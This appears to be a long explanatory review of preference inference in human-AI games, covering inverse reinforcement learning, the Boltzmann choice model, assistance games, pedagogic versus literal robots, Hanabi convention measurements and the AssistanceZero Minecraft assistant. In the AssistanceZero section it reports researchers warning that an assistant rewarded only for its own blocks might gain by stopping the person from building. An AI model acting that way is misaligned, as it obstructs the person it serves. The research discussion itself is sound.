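# Inferring and aggregating human preferences from behaviour in human-AI games

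## How choices in a game become evidence about preferences

In a human-AI game, people and an AI system each choose actions, and the result for each depends on everyone's choices. In the games covered here, the AI system should serve the people, but it cannot observe their preferences and must infer them from their actions. This problem is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, and it arises because people are bad at writing down what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

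*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person and a robot preparing a meal together. The person wants either a sandwich (two portions of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomato). The robot does not know which, and the person cannot tell it. At each step, each of them prepares one portion of one ingredient, or nothing. Both score 1 if they end up with the meal the person wanted, and 0 otherwise.

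The robot's task has three steps. First, it has to infer what the person wants. Holding a tomato suggests the person wants soup, but holding meat doesn't indicate which meal they want because both recipes need it. Second, if there is more than one preference, the robot has to aggregate them. Two cooks may want different meals, or one cook may crave the sandwich and also want to eat more vegetables. Third, it has to solve the game, which means choosing its own actions based on those preferences.

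A reward function represents a person's preferences by giving a number to each outcome or action. In the kitchen, it gives 1 to the right meal. The preference parameter, θ, is the hidden quantity that determines the person's reward function, here "sandwich" or "soup". A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of a task for a single decision-maker. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. The value of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and acting well afterwards.

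### Reading a preference off an action

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual MDP problem by inferring the reward function from observed behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021) mention recorded car trajectories at freeway entry ramps, from which an IRL method could learn how a typical driver trades speed against safety when merging.

Behaviour alone is not enough to identify a person's preferences. A reward function that gives zero to everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits anything a driver does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore began by characterising the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a first author's retrospective on an early paper about assistive robots, describes a second problem: the same act can reflect a preference,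 a bias that would show up whatever the person wanted, or some mixture. Telling these apart requires an assumption about how people choose.

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred preference is used for. A preference is identifiable if enough observed behaviour would determine it, apart from differences that don't affect that use. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. The ambiguity may therefore be harmless when a system copies a driver on the same road, but it is less clearly harmless when a robot has to do something the person never did.

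The assumption that most work makes is the Boltzmann choice model. A person with preference θ picks action *a* with probability

P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a, θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′, θ)),

where Q(a, θ) is the value of the action under θ and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The rationality parameter β says how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability piles up on the best one.

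Bayes' rule then turns an observed action into evidence. The assistant starts with a belief b, a probability for each possible θ. After seeing action *a* it multiplies each probability by the chance that a person with that preference would have acted so, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

b′(θ) = b(θ) × P(a | θ) / Σ b(θ′) × P(a | θ′).

Suppose a person has one of two goals, which the assistant considers equally likely, and chooses between two actions. The first action is worth 1 under the first goal and 0 under the second, and the other action is worth the reverse. The person takes the first action. With β = 1, someone with the first goal would do this with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and someone with the second goal with probability 0.27. The assistant's belief in the first goal therefore rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.525 and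 0.475, so the belief rises only to about 0.525. The same action is weaker evidence when the assistant thinks the person is less reliable.

In this example, each such action multiplies the odds in favour of the first goal by exp(β), so ten of them at β = 0.1 shift the odds as much as one at β = 1.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the person has β = 0.1 but the assistant assumes β = 5. The person takes the worse action almost half the time, and after one such slip the assistant is more than 99% sure of the wrong goal. If the assistant had underestimated β instead, it would only have learned slowly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports the same asymmetry from theory and experiment. It also reports that estimating β from data helps, even when the person's errors are systematic biases rather than Boltzmann noise.

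The model is popular largely because it applies so widely. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that many kinds of behaviour fit it once one asks what else the person could have done. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it on, so the robot can treat the act as a comparison between stopping now and whatever it was about to do, and infer that its plan probably had a low reward. Similarly, someone who picks the better of two chatbot answers is choosing from a set of two. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to such comparisons and trains a language model to score well on it. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), the Boltzmann assumption is still standard in RLHF, usually with a single fixed β.

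This formula is a modelling choice. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person's choices are nearly optimal on average, then taking the most spread-out distribution that meets that condition. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes an equally plausible alternative, common in marketing research, in which people maximise a utility that fluctuates at random. It argues that inferring human values accurately will take richer models of bounded rationality than either. All of these are human models, meaning rules that predict what a person with given preferences will do in a given situation.

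### From watching to playing

Classical IRL assumes that a person acts alone while the machine watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two problems with using this method to build a helpful robot, one of which is easy to fix. A robot that watches someone drink coffee in the morning will learn that coffee has high reward, but it should not seek coffee for itself. Its objective should be to maximize the person's reward, which it learns about by watching.

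The other fault is more fundamental. A person who knows that a helper is present has reason to act differently. A cook who would fetch the bread herself if she were alone may leave it to a robot beside her, and an observer who expects her to act as if she were alone will wrongly count this as evidence that she doesn't want a sandwich. She may also choose an action because of what the robot will learn from it.

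An assistance game builds the helper in from the start. The formal definition has these parts:

- a set of states S, such as the possible contents of the kitchen counter;
- two sets of actions, one for the person and one for the assistant;
- transition probabilities, which give the next state from the present state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible preference parameters, of which the person alone observes the true one, θ;
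- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), shared by both players, where a_H and a_R are the person's and the assistant's actions;
- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which says how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a starting state and θ drawn at random from the prior. The players then act, at the same time or in turn, and both receive the same reward, which the assistant cannot calculate without knowing θ. A solution is a pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Because the reward is shared, both players gain when the assistant learns θ, even without a separate bonus for communication.

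The term "assistance game" now covers two models that began this line of work. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) described the first, a hidden-goal MDP, in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, which developed an earlier conference paper of the same title. Their assistant watches a person pursue an unknown goal and takes turns with them, but the person follows a fixed policy that is part of the environment and takes no account of the assistant or its beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player in the game and named the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

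According to the retrospective *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper*, the framework never gained much traction because it was too hard to apply to large models and because RLHF, in which no person acts alongside the AI system, had become the default by 2022. That was a fair summary of the period. Since then, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, have solved a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier work had handled fewer than 20. Theoretical work also continues in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026).

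### Choosing an action under a belief

The simplest version of the solving step holds the person's policy fixed. Suppose the cook acts only on the state of the kitchen and her own wish, and never plans around the robot. The robot's task is then to find a best response, the policy that does best given hers. It can treat her as part of the environment, with her wish as the one hidden variable.

This makes the robot's problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see the full state and has to rely on observations that depend on it. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the general equivalence to Shah and colleagues (2020). The full state is the pair (s, θ), where θ never changes and the robot sees only s. Each action of the cook is an observation, and her policy gives the probability of that action under each θ, so the robot can use Bayes'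 rule to update its beliefs about θ.

The robot can plan with a policy that takes only the current state and its belief about θ as inputs. The belief already includes whatever the history reveals about θ, so the robot can choose the same action after any two histories that lead to the same state and belief. It therefore doesn't need a separate plan for every possible history, the number of which grows rapidly with the length of the game.

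In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and all values are equally likely at first. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a person with θ below 1/3 makes two staples, one with θ above 2/3 makes two paperclips, and anyone in between makes one of each. If the robot sees two staples, it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with all values in that range equally likely and a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected value of 90 × 5/6 = 75, compared with 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes staples. If it sees one of each, the mean is 1/2, and it makes the mixed batch because that is worth 50, while 90 of either kind have an expected value of 45.

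Acting on the mean is right there because the robot has nothing left to learn. Earlier in a game, an action can also be worth taking because it saves time or yields information. In the kitchen, the robot can safely start with meat, which both recipes need, and see what the cook does next. If she prepares bread, it adds the second slice, and if she prepares tomato, it adds another. A planner has to look ahead through all the beliefs that might arise, which takes a lot of computation. Fern and colleagues proved that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Their proof relies on a case they call pathological, in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

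For ordinary cases they used a shortcut. For each possible goal, the assistant works out how good each of its actions would be if it knew that goal, then averages the results, weighted by its belief in each goal. This assumes that all uncertainty about the goal will disappear after one step, so the assistant never acts only to gather information. They tested the method on 12 computer science graduate students, using a Boltzmann model as the initial estimate of each student's policy. In one game, the student crossed a grid of rooms to fetch an object while the assistant opened doors. Two variants of the method cut the student's actions by 55% and 51%, whereas opening doors at random would have cut them by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut them by 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the two variants cut actions by 64% and 54%. These are large reductions for such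 a crude planner, but both tasks were easy enough that people play them nearly optimally, and a Boltzmann model with a high β fits that kind of play best.

Once the cook plans around the robot, she is no longer a fixed part of its environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the whole game still reduces to a POMDP if one imagines a coordinator who instructs both players before the cook learns θ. At each step, the coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule giving the cook's action under each possible θ. With four actions each and two possible meals, there are 4² × 4 = 64 combinations. With ten meals, there are more than four million. Malik and colleagues avoided this growth. Once a plan specifies how the robot will respond to each of the cook's actions, her best action under each θ can be calculated directly, leaving only the robot's four actions to search. Lazarski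 and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, still describe planning over beliefs as too slow in general for a robot that has to respond in real time.

### More than one preference

All of this assumes a single θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, as a possible extension, a robot that serves a group with competing objectives. Such a robot has several principals, people on whose behalf it acts, and needs a rule for combining their rewards. Three simple rules recur. The robot can maximise the sum of the rewards, it can maximise the minimum, so that the worst-off person does as well as possible, or it can let a majority decide. The sum and the minimum are examples of a social welfare function, a rule that combines several people's rewards into one number. The three rules can disagree completely, as in this invented case of three diners and three dishes:

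| Dish | Ann | Ben | Cara | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Soup | 5 | 1 | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| Salad | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

Soup has the highest sum, salad the highest minimum, and the sandwich is the first choice of two diners out of three.

The choice of rule also determines how much the robot has to infer. In the Boltzmann formula, β and the rewards appear only as a product, so doubling all of Cara's rewards and halving her β leaves her behaviour unchanged. The robot therefore cannot tell from her choices whether she has strong preferences and chooses carelessly or has weak preferences and chooses carefully. This hardly matters if the robot serves only Cara, but it can change the result when the robot sums everyone's rewards. If hers are halved, the sandwich overtakes soup by 12 to 11. The minimum rule has a further weakness, since adding 5 to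 Cara's reward for every meal changes none of her choices but switches the selected meal from salad to the sandwich. Majority voting avoids both problems because it needs only each person's ranking, but it ignores how strongly people feel. Under any of these rules, people who know that the robot is learning from them may have reason to exaggerate.

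## A block-building game with two possible goals

With one person and one goal, there is nothing to aggregate, so the only problem is inference. Lazarski and Fisac study a game in which a person and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build a shape that only the person knows. The shape is either tall, with three blocks in a stack and a fourth at the side, or low, with a height of two blocks. The person doesn't care where the shape stands or which way it faces, as long as it is upright.

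Both shapes include a first block with another on top of it, so the robot can safely add the second block, but these two blocks don't show which shape is the goal. The low shape needs the remaining two blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person places the third block, and the robot sees where it went before placing the fourth. Each correct block adds 1 to their shared score, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

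The analysis uses four models of the players, each of which responds to the one before it:

- H0, the solo person, makes the moves that would be best if she were building alone.
- R1, the literal robot, assumes that it is watching H0 and updates its belief accordingly. This is ordinary IRL.
- H2, the pedagogic person, anticipates how R1 will interpret and answer each move, and chooses with that in mind.
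- R3, the pragmatic robot, assumes that it is watching H2.

The word "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where a pragmatic listener considers both what a speaker's words literally mean and why the speaker chose them.

### The limit on literal inference

Suppose the person wants the low shape, and let b be the literal robot's belief in that shape before she places the third block. She puts the block at the side, which is her only good move. A perfectly rational solo person who wanted the low shape would do this with probability 1. One who wanted the tall shape would find both moves equally good and would choose the side with probability 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief in the low shape is

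b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × 1/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

The move doubles the odds in favour of the low shape, which is the most it can do. The odds would not rise further if the person were more rational, because the calculation already assumes that she makes no mistakes. If the robot allowed for mistakes, the same move would raise its belief by less. In *One Step to Alignment*, a Princeton senior thesis, Lazarski (2026) had already proved that such a limit exists.

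With b = 0.25, the robot's belief that the person wants the low shape rises to 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. Placing another block at the side scores 2 if she wants the low shape and 0 if she wants the tall one, so its expected score is 0.8. Placing a block on top scores 0 if she wants the low shape and 2 if she wants the tall one, so its expected score is 1.2. The robot therefore puts its block on top and completes the tall shape.

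The person can't prevent this by moving differently. If she puts the third block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape, adds a block at the side and completes that shape. The same thing happens whenever b is below 1/3, because 2b/(1 + b) is then below 1/2. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot incorrigible in this situation, meaning that nothing the person does can correct its mistake.

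More generally, suppose *k* moves are equally good for the true goal, *m* moves are equally good for the only alternative, and the *m* moves include all *k*. Observing one of the *k* moves multiplies the odds of the true goal by m/k, which is 2/1 in the block game. When the two sets of moves are identical, the factor is 1 and the robot learns nothing, as with the first block.

### How signalling removes the limit

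The pedagogic person considers how the literal robot will respond. In this step the model treats the literal robot as slightly unreliable, using the Boltzmann formula for its choices too. With b = 0.25 and a rationality parameter of 1 for the robot, it answers a block at the side with another at the side about 40% of the time. After a block on top, it makes the correct move for the tall shape about 88% of the time. Her expected scores are then:

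| Third block | If she wants the low shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to put the block on top, even though both moves would be equally good if she were building alone. That move makes her goal obvious, whereas putting the block at the side might lead the robot to build the wrong thing. Someone who wants the low shape still prefers the side, so the pragmatic robot can treat a block there as a sign of the low shape. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot's belief in the low shape goes to 1 from any starting point above 0, and it completes that shape.

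At b = 0.25, a move can become a signal only if the literal robot is assumed to err sometimes. A literal robot that never erred would build the tall shape after either move, so the person's choice would make no difference to the result.

Lazarski and Fisac checked the result by calculation in this game, without human participants. As β, the person's rationality parameter, increased, the literal robot's belief levelled off at 2b/(1 + b), while the pragmatic robot's belief approached 1. The speed of that approach depends heavily on the prior, b. With b = 0.25 and the literal robot's parameter kept at 1, their formulas give the pragmatic robot a belief of 0.40 at β = 1, 0.55 at β = 2 and 0.86 at β = 5. With b = 0.01, the belief passes one half only when β reaches roughly 270, at which point a person would almost never choose a move that was worse by even 0.02 points. The required β is so high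 because the literal robot is already so sure of the tall shape that someone who wants that shape has very little reason to signal. The pragmatic robot can overcome any prior in the limit, but real people may be far from that limit.

The method is exact only in *action-separable* games, which meet two conditions. First, the pedagogic person must have at least one best move for every goal, and no move may be best for more than one goal. Second, when she signals the goal with one of these moves and the robot makes its best reply, they must achieve as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. When both conditions hold, the pedagogic person and the pragmatic robot are in equilibrium and no other pair of policies can do better, so there is no need to consider an H4 or an R5. An algorithm can check the conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times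 the number of moves available to each player, which avoids the slow planning over beliefs that assistance games usually require.

The first condition is demanding because it requires at least as many distinguishable moves as goals. Only two moves are available here, so a third possible shape would violate it. Lazarski and Fisac leave games in which one move fits several goals to future work.

### Teaching at a cost

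Signalling can also be worthwhile when the person gives up some value to do it, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2016 with the paperclip example described earlier. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she ignored the robot, she would make one of each only when θ was exactly 0.5, because otherwise two of the more valuable item are worth more. A literal robot that sees two staples therefore infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples.

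Suppose θ is 0.49. If the person makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the robot's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1 and the robot responds with its mixed batch, worth 50, for a total of 51. She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making two staples leads to a total of 92 × (1 − θ), which is less than 51 whenever θ is above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, she should make one of each for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92. Demonstrating as if alone is therefore not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects that kind of demonstration.

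They then tested the idea in a simulated grid world. During the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot from the middle of a map. They then moved the robot to a random position, where it acted alone using what it had inferred about the rewards. Either 3 or 10 features of the map determined the reward at each location, and the experiment used 500 random settings of the features' weights. One simulated person, the expert, collected as much reward as possible. The other, the teacher, gave up some reward to follow a path whose features better matched what the robot would expect from someone with her preferences. In one example, the expert went straight to the best location and stayed there, while the teacher visited both of the good areas.

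The robot learned more from the teacher on all three measures: the reward it lost by not knowing the true preferences, the error in its estimated rewards, and the difference between the behaviour implied by the estimated and the true rewards. The effects were very large (F > 962 for each). A follow-up varied how rational the robot expected the person to be, and the robot lost the least reward at an intermediate setting. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, many different preferences would lead to the same path, which is a form of the difficulty with the third block. The experiment is good evidence that teaching helps when the teacher knows how the robot learns, but it can't show whether real people would teach this way.

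These robots still read the person literally. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) added a robot that expects to be taught. They modelled the person as noisily rational and looked for a fixed point, where her way of signalling and the robot's way of interpreting her are each suited to the other. In a simulated kitchen with four recipes and β = 5, the pair made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the person acted as an expert and the robot read her literally. At β = 1 the figures were 29% and 24%, so the advantage also depends on a fairly reliable person.

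Malik and colleagues used the faster planning method described earlier to solve larger games of this kind. They found that the cook can signal her goal through actions that would make no sense if she were working alone. In the sandwich-or-soup game, the robot starts with meat. The cook prepares tomato if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Preparing bread would help make the sandwich, but it wouldn't reveal her goal, because soup needs bread too. If she does nothing, a pragmatic robot can infer that she didn't want tomato.

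A signal like that works only if both players use the same convention. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person with a red and a blue button. Pressing blue could mean "fetch the blue object", but it could equally mean "fetch the red one" if both players understood it that way, so both conventions are equilibria. Lazarski and Fisac argue that in the block game, how the person would naturally act alone determines the convention, because both players can start from that behaviour and work out the same signals.

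### When people do not teach

The main objection is that people may not be signalling at all. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: reading a teacher literally, or reading ordinary behaviour as teaching. The block game with b = 0.25 gives a concrete answer. If a quarter of people want the low shape and everyone is perfectly rational within their model, these are the chances of building the right shape:

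| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Solo person | 75% | 62.5% |
| Pedagogic person | 75% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right for three people in four. The pragmatic robot always builds the right shape for people who signal. But a solo person who wants the tall shape puts the third block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot takes this as a request for the low shape.

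Milli and Dragan proved that the pairings come in this order, allowing for ties, in any game where the players share a reward. The pragmatic robot is the best partner for a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot can't improve the result. The pedagogic person does at least as well with the literal robot as the solo person does, because she chooses her actions to work best with that robot. The literal robot is the best partner for a solo person, so replacing it with a pragmatic one can't improve the result either. A robot that wrongly assumes the person isn't teaching therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes she is.

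Lazarski and Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. This is true in the block game. With a pragmatic robot, anyone can get either shape by choosing the right move, whereas with a literal robot that starts at b = 0.25, nobody can get the low shape. But the objection is about what the robot will achieve with people as they are, and a person who wants the tall shape benefits from the extra control only if she realises that she should put her block on top.

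Which robot does better on average then depends on how many people signal. In the block game with b = 0.25, the pragmatic robot does better if more than a third of people signal. With b = 0.01, about 98% would have to.

People change their behaviour when someone asks them to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, first presented in 2016, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to cross a grid in which some coloured tiles were safe and others lost them points. Participants who earned points only for their own route took efficient routes. Those who also earned whatever another person scored after watching them went out of their way to cross several safe colours, and sometimes looped back and forth between them. A standard IRL algorithm learned the rewards better from this second group.

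Milli and Dragan reused these data, from 60 participants, to test both kinds of robot. The pragmatic robot did worse than the literal robot with people who were not teaching, as the theory predicts. It also did slightly worse with people who were teaching, but that difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that people varied. A model of teaching was the better fit for only 70% of the people the experimenters had asked to teach, and for about 10% of the rest. If people divided the same way in the block game, the pragmatic robot would build the right shape about 89% of the time with people asked to teach and 66% with the rest, compared with 75% for the literal robot in both groups.

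This variation doesn't fully explain the result. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught, the pragmatic robot was right 90% of the time and still beat the literal one. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving the robot a more accurate model, which mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour, did not help. Milli and Dragan also proved that one model can predict people's actions better than another and yet be worse for inferring their goals. Inference depends on how much more likely an action is under one goal than under another, and a model can get that comparison wrong while predicting most actions well.

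The simulations by Malik and colleagues also suggest that the person's behaviour matters more than the robot's. In a game with four recipes, pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time on average when the cook taught. When she didn't, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 41% if she was noisy. With a teaching cook, a literal robot that expected her to make no mistakes did as well as the pragmatic robots. In a pilot study with 12 people, the pragmatic robot did clearly better only in the hardest version, with five recipes, though 10 of the 12 preferred it. The experimenters had told participants which robot expected to be taught, so the pilot is weak evidence of what people do unprompted.

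### What players convey in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi offers evidence from people who were not instructed to teach. Players cooperate to build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5. They can see their partner's cards but not their own. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to name a colour or a number and point out every matching card in the partner's hand. Playing a card that doesn't fit loses a life, and the third such mistake ends the game. The hidden information is about cards rather than preferences, but the question is still whether a partner's choice of action conveys more than its literal content.

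Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, devised a way to measure this. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, counting every hand consistent with the hints and visible cards and ignoring why the partner chose those hints. In one example, this leaves eight equally likely possibilities for a card, three of them playable, so its literal chance of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these chances minus the actual failure rate. They proved that the gap approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what the game reveals, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

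They applied the measure to 425 games between people on a public website, 2,035 games that an earlier study had recorded between people and three AI agents, and 4,900 simulated games between simple rule-based agents. The three AI agents differ in a way that resembles the levels of the block game. Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses each hint to prompt a particular action. Full does the same and also interprets a person's hints as signals to play or discard a card.

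| Whose plays | Partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People | Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People | Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People | Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Rule-based agents | Rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

People took similar literal risks with all three agents, but their risky plays succeeded much more often with the two that chose hints by intent. Differences between participants don't explain this, since all 22 people who had played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full. In games between people, always playing the literally safest card on the same turns would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the cards people actually chose. These players may use conventions more than most, since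 the website's community publishes a system of them.

The gap on the AI agents' own plays is more directly relevant to the objection, because in those plays the person gives the hints and the machine interprets them. The literal calculation predicted that Full's plays would fail 32.3% of the time, but they failed 15.4% of the time, a gap of +16.9 points. If Full used only the information in the game, which the study did not verify, its human partners must have conveyed more than the literal content of their hints. This is evidence against the idea that people give a machine only literal information unless someone tells them to teach.

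Full was not necessarily the better partner. Intentional and Outer interpreted hints literally, played almost only cards they were certain they could play, and almost never failed. Intentional had the highest mean score, 12.1 out of 25, and Outer had the lowest, 2.9. The scoring favours caution, because a third failure reduces the score to zero. Even so, the most successful agent made its own intentions easy to read and took people's hints literally. That fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that it may be better to build robots that are easy to teach than robots that assume they are being taught.

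Further evidence comes from agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, which builds up levels of interpretation much as the block game does. Level 1 agents interpret past actions almost literally, and agents at each later level interpret them as the actions of agents one level below. When agents of the same level played together, the gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4 at level 2 and 21.7 at level 5. Failures fell from 6.3% at level 1 to 3.0% at level 2 and then changed little.

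*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) found that human players had a larger gap than agents at any of the five levels but did no better than level 2 on the conventions that both used, so people's conventions are not simply a higher level of this process. Their advantage came mostly from hints that point to a card other than the ones they touch, which agents did not learn to use at any level. People may also have trouble when a partner doesn't share such conventions. In the study by Fukushima and colleagues, when people played with each other, 22% of the cards they played that no hint had pointed to failed, against a literal prediction of 69%. When people played such cards with an AI partner, 84% failed, against a prediction of 72%. The measure can't establish why, but people reading meanings into the agents' hints that weren't there would produce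 this pattern. A pragmatic robot can make the same mistake about people if it works out its conventions from a model and people use different ones.

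## Building houses in Minecraft with an assistant that cannot see the plan

The robot in the block game can keep a probability for each possible shape and work out the best reply to every move because there are only two shapes. Laidlaw and colleagues study a game where this is impossible because there are about 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game with a world made of cubic blocks. The person sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the building site. The assistant sees the site and everything the person does there, but not the blueprint. The players cannot send each other messages.

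The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, each player can wait, move in one of six directions, break a block or place one. Counting every location and block type, there are more than 20,000 actions, though few are possible at any given moment. The houses come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked, and Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger ones to fit.

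The hidden preference parameter θ is the plan of the house. Let d(s, θ) be the edit distance, the smallest number of blocks the players would have to place or break to turn the current state s into the plan. If their actions lead to a new state s′, both players receive

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

Placing or breaking a block correctly therefore gives a reward of 1, and doing so incorrectly gives a reward of −1. Before discounting, the rewards add up to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end, whoever did the work. The formula does not separately penalise the person's effort. The assistant gets more reward by getting more of the house built before time runs out, or by getting it built sooner, since later rewards count for less.

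Some kinds of help need little knowledge of the plan. Once the person has marked the outline of a foundation, the assistant can dig out the rest, but it can't add the final decorations without knowing exactly what she wants.

### Why trial and error produced an idle assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues began by looking for a best response to a fixed human model, fitted to real players. They first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that plays many games and makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learns to build a house when it can see the plan, but when it couldn't, the assistant it produced built 0.0% of the house on average.

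The reward helps to explain this. If the assistant places a block that has probability p of being correct, its expected immediate reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. An untrained assistant choosing among ten block types and hundreds of locations is almost always wrong. Early in training, it therefore learns most clearly that placing and breaking blocks loses points, while doing nothing does not.

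To get past this stage, the assistant would have to learn to predict the plan while also learning to act on its predictions, but the reward is too noisy for it to learn both. The reward includes points from the person's actions, which the assistant influences only indirectly, and the assistant sometimes loses a point even for a sensible guess.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks and adding a separate training signal for correct placements. Together with a simpler network, these changes raised its share of the building to 7.2%. The researchers warn that the first change could be dangerous because the players no longer share a reward, so the assistant might gain if it stopped the person from building and placed the blocks itself.

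### Predicting the plan and searching ahead

AssistanceZero is a method that separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search. Tree search simulates possible sequences of moves and favours those that turn out best, which requires information about the state each move leads to and the reward it brings. The Minecraft assistant lacks this information, because the next state depends partly on what the person does and the reward depends on the plan, which it cannot see.

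AssistanceZero therefore has a network that predicts both. The network takes in the history of the game so far and has four outputs:

| Output | What it gives | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A probability for each action of the assistant | The probabilities that tree search arrived at |
| Value | The expected total of future rewards | The discounted rewards that followed |
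| Plan | A probability for each block type at each location | The true plan |
| Person's action | A probability for each action of the person | The action the person took |

The training program chooses the plan at the start of each simulated game, so it can check the predicted plan against the real one. The assistant never sees the real plan while playing.

The plan output replaces the exact use of Bayes' rule in smaller games. No computer could store a probability for each of 10^400 plans, but the network outputs only 10 probabilities for each of 1,100 locations, or 11,000 numbers. These are enough to calculate the expected reward of an action, because each location contributes to the edit distance separately. They don't record which blocks go together, but the network can still use such patterns when it reads a longer history. For example, if the person breaks one block at the top of a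 wall, the network can lower the probability of blocks along the whole row.

This output tends to fit the most recent houses too closely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise predictions that drift from those the network made when it first recorded a given history. In a small test, removing the penalty lowered the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%, though each figure has a margin of error of about five points. Without a memory of earlier steps, the assistant built nothing useful.

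Tree search uses the four outputs to choose an action. It starts from the current history and runs many simulations, each of which goes through these steps:

1. Choose the assistant's action *a* with the highest score, Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q(h, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that took *a* after history h, and π(a | h) is its probability from the policy output. N(h) is the number of choices the search has made at h, and N(h, a) is how many of them were *a*. The constant c determines how much weight the search gives to promising actions that it has rarely tried.
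2. Draw an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the next state from the two actions, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted plans.
4. Repeat these steps until the simulation reaches a history that the search hasn't seen before, then run the network on that history.
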